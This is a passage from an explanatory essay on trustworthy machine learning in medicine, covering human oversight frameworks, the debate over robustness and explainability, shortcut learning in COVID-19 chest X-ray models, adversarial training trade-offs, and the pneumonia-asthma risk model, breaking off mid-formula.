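# Human oversight and comprehensibility as requirements for trustworthy machine learning

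## What trustworthy machine learning is said to require

Trustworthy machine learning is machine learning that people have good grounds to rely on for a given use, whether or not they actually trust it. Governments, companies and researchers have written many lists of requirements for it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) condenses these lists to six requirements: human agency and oversight, fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and accuracy, privacy and security, and accountability. Researchers disagree about whether a model that is accurate, and stays accurate under disturbance, must also be one that experts understand and that someone can check and overrule.

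Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to rely on a model that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The vendor reports high accuracy on scans from other hospitals, but the hospital still has to find out whether the model will do as well on its own scanners and patients. Its radiologists will want to know why the model flagged one scan and not another. Someone also has to notice when the model misses a bleed, early enough to act.

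### Robustness and comprehensibility

Robustness is a model's ability to keep its performance despite disturbed inputs or changed conditions. Holzinger (2021), in *The Next Frontier*, concentrates on disturbed inputs, such as images with noise, blur or altered contrast. In one well-known failure, a change to a few pixels in a picture of a skin lesion, too slight for a doctor to see, turns the model's answer from malignant to benign. Engineers defend against this with adversarial training, which finds the worst error that a permitted disturbance could cause on each training example and minimises the average of those errors, rather than the average error on the original data. Holzinger thinks an expert in the field should decide which disturbances to permit. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, notes that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on undisturbed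 inputs, and by more for some classes than for others.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) describes a common mistake with early medical models. Developers trained a model on data from hospital A, saw it do well there, and concluded that it would do well at hospital B, although their evidence covered only hospital A. Training against small disturbances does not solve this problem, because a new hospital can differ in ways that nobody thought to include among those disturbances.

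Comprehensibility is the degree to which the people concerned can understand how a model reaches its outputs. One way to achieve it is to use an interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted factors. The other is to provide a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of why an opaque model gave an output, such as a heatmap of the parts of a scan that counted most. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the opaque model on cases similar to the one being explained, and shows the user the weights.

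The simple formula in LIME does not make the model's decisions, though. Boris Babic and colleagues explain, in a passage that appears in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, that the opaque function remains the basis for the decisions and the explanation only approximates it. An explanation can therefore sound sensible and still be wrong about the model. A Hastings Center Report article, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, replies that even an approximation can give doctors a working grasp of the model and make doctor and model more accurate together.

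### Human oversight

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Kowald and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, such as a physician who reviews each diagnosis a model suggests, from a human on the loop, such as an operator who remotely monitors an autonomous vehicle and intervenes only in an emergency.

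People in these roles can over-rely on a model, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A radiologist shows this bias by looking less closely at a scan because the model has not flagged it. Complementarity means that human and model together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that people and models often make different kinds of errors. Complementarity is therefore possible in principle, because each can correct some of the other's errors.

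In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what oversight should consist of. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the resulting framework, defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, someone has to assign the role and train the person for it, so a doctor who happens to be in the room does not count as an overseer. On this definition, effectiveness is how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature that never changes an outcome would have no effectiveness.

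Gaube and colleagues give oversight three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** People take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They need to know enough about the situation to do so safely.
- **Error detection.** People spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them.
- **Synergy.** People correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where human and model together beat either alone. This is complementarity under another name.

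They also argue that one person at a screen is seldom enough, and divide the work into at least three layers.

| Layer | What overseers do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs | A radiologist corrects an error in the report on one patient |
| Systemic | Watch performance over many cases; retrain or redesign the system | A developer sees performance drift and retrains the model |
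| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining |

The layers describe roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output is working in one layer, and if she then reports the pattern to the developers, she alerts people in another.

In every layer, the overseer needs both the understanding to see a fault and the power to act on it. A radiologist may see that the model has missed a bleed but be unable to act, because the hospital's software sends patients to treatment by the model's score and gives her no way to change it. A junior doctor may be allowed to override anything but see only a probability on the screen, and so lack the understanding to spot a fault. Gaube and colleagues list what monitoring and intervention each require. To monitor well, overseers must get the right information in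 time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene well, they need authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. Where these are missing, oversight leaves people responsible for harm that they cannot prevent. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems.

The framework is a proposal with little evidence behind it so far. Gaube and colleagues filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template suffer less harm. They also leave room for disagreement about what "understanding" must include. An overseer must be able to recognise a wrong output, which might require insight into how the model works or only a good record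 of where it fails.

### Whether reliability is enough

Holzinger holds that robustness and explainability (the usual word in this debate for comprehensibility) are both necessary. The most powerful models lack both. Small changes in the input disrupt their results, and nobody can say why they gave a particular result. Medical data are noisy and rarely match the training data, so models will fail, and a medical professional must be able to understand a result and then confirm or reject it. Human experts generalise from few examples and know which causes are plausible, so they can recognise when a model has picked up an artefact, though Holzinger writes that a human expert helps "sometimes, of course not always". He also expects more of explanations than most do. A heatmap shows which parts of an image counted for the model, but how much causal understanding an expert gets from it remains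 to be measured. His paper argues for this combination and does not test whether it leads to better decisions.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against requiring explanations from medical models. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out his reasoning before disputing it. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and the evidence that it did was enough to justify them. On this view, demanding explanations from a model holds it to a standard that doctors do not meet. If the demand leads a hospital to choose a less accurate model, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo needless tests. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models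 against critics who have called the preference for them a "lethal prejudice". Much of this dispute depends on whether the more accurate model is also the more opaque one. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and found no clear one. Where an interpretable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to avoid it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory of why reliability can be enough. They call it computational reliabilism. People are justified in believing a model's result if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence bear on that:

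- checks of the model against known solutions and against experimental data
- analysis of whether its results survive changes in its assumptions
- its history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

Accuracy on a test set is only a part of this.

Durán and Jongsma argue that relying on explanations leads to a regress. If a second algorithm explains the first, the user needs a reason to believe that the explanation is correct, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations but a much weaker one to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm to explain them. Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to transparency than their title suggests. They would add it to the list of reliability indicators and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require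 it.

Durán and Jongsma agree with Holzinger on oversight. They argue that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. Their example is a model that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, for safety. Another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, and however accurate it is, it doesn't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore keep humans in the loop to weigh what should follow from the result.

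Shen goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He holds that trust requires a contract stating the tasks the model must do, the data it will be given and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is the probability, given all the evidence about its behaviour, that it will fulfil the contract. Interpretability is not necessary because anyone who can run the model at will on any data can gather that evidence without looking inside. It is not sufficient either, since programmers read their code and still test it, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of how it works. Shen concludes that, for complex models, being able to run the model is both necessary and sufficient for judging its trustworthiness.

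The argument is valid given its definitions, but they are hard to meet. A hospital often cannot write down everything it expects of a model, and it has no data yet from next year's patients or scanner. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort, and that inspecting a model's internals can help most when the contract is vague or data are scarce. Distribution shift causes harm under these same conditions.

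In reply, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so its accuracy can differ from the model's. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could revise their answers after seeing those of a model that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without the model and 53.9% with it, even though correct answers earned them money. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. The drop in accuracy is small, so the safer conclusion is that seeing a far more accurate model's answers did not improve theirs.

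People can also rely on a model too much. Among 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 did 40% better on product ideas than colleagues without it, but 23% worse on a business problem for which the model lacked context. Those who had received brief training in using it did worst of all on that problem. People also adjust little to what they are told about a model. In another experiment, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Laypeople doing short online tasks do not represent radiologists well, so the sizes of these effects may differ among radiologists.

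Buijsman adds that explanations help people correct mistakes. Someone contesting a refused claim may accept every fact in the file but object to the reasoning, which she can only do if she knows what the reasoning was. Engineers also need to know why a model erred. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but most errors are subtler.

The evidence that explanations deliver these benefits is mixed. In most experiments, showing people the weight of each factor, or what change would have altered the output, improved their decisions little or not at all. Buijsman replies that the participants did not understand the model any better either, so these studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. That is fair, but his case then depends on a handful of studies in which explanations, some of them designed for checking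 the model, did reduce over-reliance. He also concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

His own proposal is to keep opaque models away from the final decision. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests hypotheses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can justify it with the test results. A health insurer automatically pays the claims that a model scores highly, and an employee examines the rest without the model's help, so a person can give reasons for every refusal.

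The two sides have since moved closer together. Durán co-wrote Ferrario and colleagues' paper, which attributes reliability to the human and the model as a team and treats a record of complementarity as one sign of it. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against opaque models that act on their own, but no equally good case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Neither work establishes how much an overseer has to understand.

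### Two tests of successful oversight

Whether oversight has worked depends on the alternative. If the hospital could let the model run by itself, oversight has worked if the radiologist and model together do better than the model alone. If they don't, the radiologist adds cost and perhaps error. If the alternative is to go without the model, the pair only has to do no worse than the radiologist alone.

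Complementarity requires a pair to do better than both the human alone and the model alone, and a pair can beat one without beating the other. Suppose radiologists alone catch 80 bleeds in 100, the model alone catches 90, and the two together catch 85. The hospital catches more bleeds than it did before it brought in the model, but it would catch still more by using the model alone. If the radiologists alone catch 90 and the model alone catches 80, the pair does better than the model but worse than the radiologists would by themselves.

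In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results where experimenters also tested the AI alone, the pairs averaged 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better, the human or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks, so the averages provide little evidence about any particular hospital.

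How well a human and an AI perform together depends heavily on which is better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The pair usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans, but beat both when the humans were better. If that pattern holds, the first test becomes harder to pass as models improve.

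Both tests can also mislead if they rest on a single average. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a gain over all cases can hide a loss for one group of patients, and that two poor performers can do better together than either does alone and still perform poorly. The tests also need the correct answers, which are known only afterwards. A hospital can therefore use them to judge whether its arrangement worked last year, but not to help a radiologist decide whether to override the model on a current scan.

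## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and traced most of their performance to shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. Many of these shortcuts, such as the style of the letters printed on an X-ray, indicated where the image came from.

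### The COVID-19 X-ray study

Developers had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement in Dataset I. For comparison, they built Dataset II using only images from the Valencia region of Spain.

| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
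| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

In Dataset I, any consistent difference between the two sources also separates the patients with COVID-19 from the rest. In an account by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because a model can succeed by recognising datasets without learning anything about the disease. The common remedy of training a model to ignore where its data came from cannot work here, because the model would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

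The researchers trained a standard image network on each dataset and tested it on new images from the same sources and on images from the other dataset. Models trained on Dataset I did well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on the Valencia images. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, so "half" presumably means half of the advantage over guessing. They had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it also did well on new images from the same sources and badly on images from the other dataset.

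DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models showed the same gap, which suggests that the network's complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They checked this because the label "COVID-19" might have had different meanings in the two datasets. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray.

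The researchers first made heatmaps to find out what the models relied on. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained a generative network to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it, and the reverse. The network made lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders.

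Finally, they edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without it, and divided them by about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. Heatmaps had suggested the markers as a possible cause, and this experiment confirmed that they changed the output.

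The models probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Two kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving right answers when someone alters the input slightly, in the most damaging way. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation of adversarial training as a problem of minimising a maximum:

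min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, such as an image, and y is the right answer for it.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- δ is the perturbation, the change that an attacker adds to the input.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and ε is the largest size permitted.
- L is the loss, which is higher the worse the model's answer is.
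- E is the average over the training examples.

Here "max" is the search for the worst permitted change to each example, and "min" is the training against those changes. A large image has too many permitted changes to search them all, so developers approximate the search by taking a few steps in the direction that raises the loss.

Whether a limit on perturbation size covers a change of hospital marker depends on how the developer measures size and where they set the limit. For photographs, a common limit is 4/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. Replacing one hospital's side marker with another's can turn black pixels white, a change of up to 255 steps. A model could therefore resist every perturbation within the limit and still change its diagnosis when the marker is replaced.

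Even within such limits, adversarial robustness is still incomplete in 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four leading robust classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary images and 62.3% of attacked ones. The weakest classifier's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

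Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much this protection reduces ordinary accuracy by comparing 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with models trained in the usual way. On undisturbed ImageNet photographs, the robust models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same design. Resistance to one kind of attack also does not guarantee resistance to others. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found that worst-case performance fell below random guessing.

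Reznik and colleagues also asked whether robust models classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust classifiers confidently disagree, and had 60 people choose between the two answers. On the images designed for its pairs, each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time. This is partly a result of the design, because whenever one classifier in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree. Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a robust model may still rely on features that people would not use.

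Robustness to distribution shift needs a different test. Developers collect images and diagnoses from a hospital whose data was not used in training, and compare the model's answers with the diagnoses. This test revealed the problem in the COVID-19 models, but it covers only the differences between the hospitals that someone chose to compare, and cannot show how a model will perform after one of them buys a new scanner.

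A test at a new site can also miss a shortcut that works at both sites. If more men than women have COVID-19 at two hospitals, a model that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray could use it to predict the disease at both, without finding any sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise sex at new hospitals, as well as the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. Some of the performance that the models kept in Valencia may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

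Researchers can also search a dataset for a particular shortcut before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a model can tell which images show COVID-19, that property is a possible shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these two tests may still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers or patient position.

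### How adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training a model against attacks can make it rely more on shortcuts. They analysed a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Core features determine the right answer, while spurious features are only correlated with the core ones and so can serve as shortcuts.

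For a linear model, the worst squared error that an attacker can cause on one example is (e + s)². Here e is the size of the error before the attack, and s is the furthest the attacker can push the prediction. The value of s is the limit ε multiplied by a quantity that depends on how the developer measures the perturbation:

- An l1 limit applies to the sum of the changes to all features. The attacker does best to spend it all on the feature with the largest weight, so s is ε times the largest weight.
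- An l2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here s is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- An l-infinity limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so s is ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

Under l1 and l2 limits, spreading a model's weight over more features can make it more robust, even if some of those features are spurious.

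In a made-up example, a model predicts the severity of lung disease from cloudiness in the lungs, which is the core feature, and the brightness of a side marker, which is spurious. Both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.9. True severity equals cloudiness plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Model A predicts severity from cloudiness alone, with a weight of 1. Model B gives cloudiness a weight of 0.6 and the marker's brightness a weight of 0.4. The limit ε is 0.5.

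Without an attack, A has a mean squared error of 0.01 and B has one of 0.042, so ordinary training selects A. Under an l2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can shift A's prediction by at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and B's by at most 0.5 × √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.36. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and s is the largest shift the attacker can cause, the mean squared error under attack is about σ² + 1.6σs + s². This is 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.34 for A and 0.29 for B, so adversarial training selects B, the model that uses the marker.

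| Limit on the attacker | Furthest push, A | Furthest push, B | Mean squared error, A | Mean squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| l1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| l2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| l-infinity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| l-infinity, marker on a scale three times larger | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under the l-infinity limit, B gains nothing by spreading its weight, because the attacker can change both features by the full amount allowed. It does gain if the marker varies on a scale three times larger, because B then needs a weight of only 0.13 on the marker to make the same predictions, and a change of 0.5 to the marker has less effect. This matches Moayeri and colleagues' general finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features under l1 and l2 limits, but under l-infinity limits only when the spurious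 features have a larger scale than the core ones.

B is better protected than A against the l2 attacker, but at a hospital where marker brightness is unrelated to lung disease, its mean squared error without an attack rises from 0.042 to 0.33. A's stays at 0.01.

Trained image networks behave similarly, though less uniformly. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks, ten with l2 limits and ten with l-infinity limits. One test used pictures of land birds and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds. When the background did not match, all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks lost more accuracy than their ordinarily trained counterparts. On noisy or blurred photographs, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy only in proportion to their lower ordinary accuracy. A developer who tested only for noise and blur would have missed the problem,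 because these don't change which backgrounds appear with which objects.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang identified conditions under which perturbations have the opposite effect. They trained a linear classifier on clean data with one core feature and one spurious feature, used it to generate perturbations, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the answer.

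With l-infinity perturbations, the second classifier did better if the spurious feature had only moderately matched the answer in training. It could also do better when the match was very strong, but only if the core feature separated the two classes more clearly than the spurious one did. When the match was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, either l2 or l-infinity perturbations could make the classifier worse.

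Wang and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, partly because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. If their result carries over to X-rays, Dataset I looks like the harmful case. Differences between its sources matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a printed letter is probably easier for a model to detect than faint cloudiness in the lungs.

### Who decides which features are legitimate

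All of these analyses assume that someone has already labelled the features as core or spurious. These labels cannot come from the training data, since in Dataset I side markers predicted COVID-19 as reliably as any sign in the lungs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) state in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that deciding which features are spurious ultimately requires expertise in the field. A radiologist knows, for example, that a hospital's tag has no bearing on a child's bone age. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that clinicians help design studies and identify likely shortcuts. They also want each hospital to contribute X-rays both with and without the disease.

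They later applied this to dermatology. With Lee and several dermatologists, they audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of nearly identical images, one of which a classifier rated benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined these pairs in random order, without knowing the classifier's ratings. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and every difference they could see. Together they examined thousands of images.

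The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The classifiers responded to the surrounding skin as well, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. The researchers checked the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images made one classifier more likely to predict "benign" and another more likely to predict "malignant". Since a pink tint usually comes from the lighting or the camera, the researchers judged this dependence almost certainly undesirable.

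Brown spots are harder to judge. They can indicate a history of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant", and the method could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting. If skin tone is responsible, patients with dark skin may receive more false alarms. Dermatologists could identify these concerns, but they could not determine whether each feature was legitimate from the images alone.

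Expert approval of a model's features does not guarantee accuracy either. Of the five classifiers, the one that agreed most often with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant was not the most accurate. The audit also depended on what two people could notice and describe, so it could have missed patterns that humans would not recognise as meaningful.

A shortcut may matter even if it works at every hospital, though someone who cares only about reliability, as Shen does, might question that. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a model that might infer from an X-ray that a patient is elderly, and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. The association is real, but a doctor expects the model's answer to reflect signs of disease in the image. If she has already taken the patient's age into account, she will count it twice. Even if the model were equally accurate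 everywhere, she would need to know what its answer was based on to combine it correctly with what she knows.

### Whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected

The COVID-19 researchers suspected shortcuts before they made their first heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for. They were interested in finding faults in a model before a hospital adopts it, rather than in helping a doctor with an individual patient.

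The researchers built models with known faults. In one task, a model estimated a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that group. Other faulty models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the artefact to other images made the model switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. They then compared the faulty model's explanations with those of a sound model.

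When an image contained the tag, heatmaps of the faulty model usually highlighted it. They did much worse with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. Heatmaps also often highlighted the tag for a sound model that didn't use it. If none of the inspected images contained the tag, the heatmaps gave no reliable sign of the fault. Heatmaps of the sound and faulty models differed somewhat on such images, but an engineer normally has only one model and so can't compare them.

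The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4. With heatmaps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model.

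The median fell to 2 only when participants had received a warning and saw the results of a method that measures how strongly a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. The method can test for reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to name it. The participants were judging dog breeds, so radiologists examining X-rays might do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

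These results are compatible with the success of heatmaps in the COVID-19 study. The side markers were visible in the images, and the researchers already had reason to distrust the data and checked their reading of the heatmaps by editing the images. The skin-lesion audit used altered images instead of heatmaps partly because a heatmap cannot single out a feature that covers the whole image, such as a pink tint.

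A test on its own scans gives the hospital considering a model that detects bleeding in the brain the best evidence of how accurate the model is there now, and no heatmap can replace it. But the hospital can't learn from this test which future changes could make the model fail. Radiologists and technicians know that a new scanner is due, or that emergency patients are scanned on a different machine, and they can have the model tested under those conditions. They can also say whether there is a medical reason to expect a feature the model uses to keep working, though they can be wrong, and they can only judge features that someone has found.

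## A pneumonia risk model that rated asthma patients as safer

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and at least two of them rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, so this pattern was real, unlike the printed letters and image borders that the X-ray models had relied on, which have nothing to do with disease. A hospital that used these risk models to decide whom to admit could still have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

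### The choice of a less accurate model

The project involved several institutions and aimed to cut costs without harming patients. Before a patient was admitted, a model would estimate their probability of death. Doctors would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay.

Rich Caruana helped to train the models as a graduate student, according to an interview in NCMJ, a medical journal. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that neural networks had been the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features. On a second dataset the neural networks led by only about 0.02.

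Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it, and Caruana (2017) recounts their answer in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so they had probably admitted most of these patients at once, some directly to intensive care. People with asthma also probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Faster and more intensive care had lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

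The neural network had learned from the same kind of data, so the researchers assumed it contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct that pattern, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known.

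The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive. Logistic regression was also less accurate, so it would misjudge more patients, some of whom might have died at home. Caruana and colleagues explain the decision but don't estimate how many patients either model would have harmed, so they don't show that it was the better one.

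### Why new data would have confirmed the rule

The records showed how often asthma patients died under the care they usually received, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how often these patients would die without that care.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 5% die under the usual care, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. The records contain only the 5% rate, because doctors rarely send these patients home. A model that predicts 5%, and so rates asthma patients as safer than the others, therefore fits the records. It also predicts accurately for next year's asthma patients at the same hospitals, because they receive the same care and about 5% of them die. The prediction becomes wrong only when doctors act on it and withhold the care that kept the death rate low.

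More data of this kind would only make the estimate of 5% more precise. Testing the model with small changes to the inputs, such as errors in a blood pressure reading, would not expose the problem either. Testing at another hospital revealed the fault in the X-ray models, but here it would confirm the rule if doctors there also treated asthma patients quickly and intensively. Researchers could measure the 20% directly only by sending asthma patients home and counting the deaths. Caruana (2017) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that collecting such data would be unethical.

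This is a problem for Shen's view that running a model on enough data is sufficient to judge it. A hospital could require in Shen's contract that the model predict the risk of patients treated at home, but it would have no data to check this for asthma patients. The doctors recognised the danger without such data because they knew how they had treated these patients.

The same rule could be useful elsewhere. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care wants to know how many patients will survive under the usual treatment. For that purpose, a lower risk for asthma patients is correct.

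### A model that doctors can read

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second pneumonia dataset with a kind of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. For a probability of death, its formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower.
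- β₀ is a baseline score, the same for every patient.
- xⱼ is one feature, such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that turns its value into a score.
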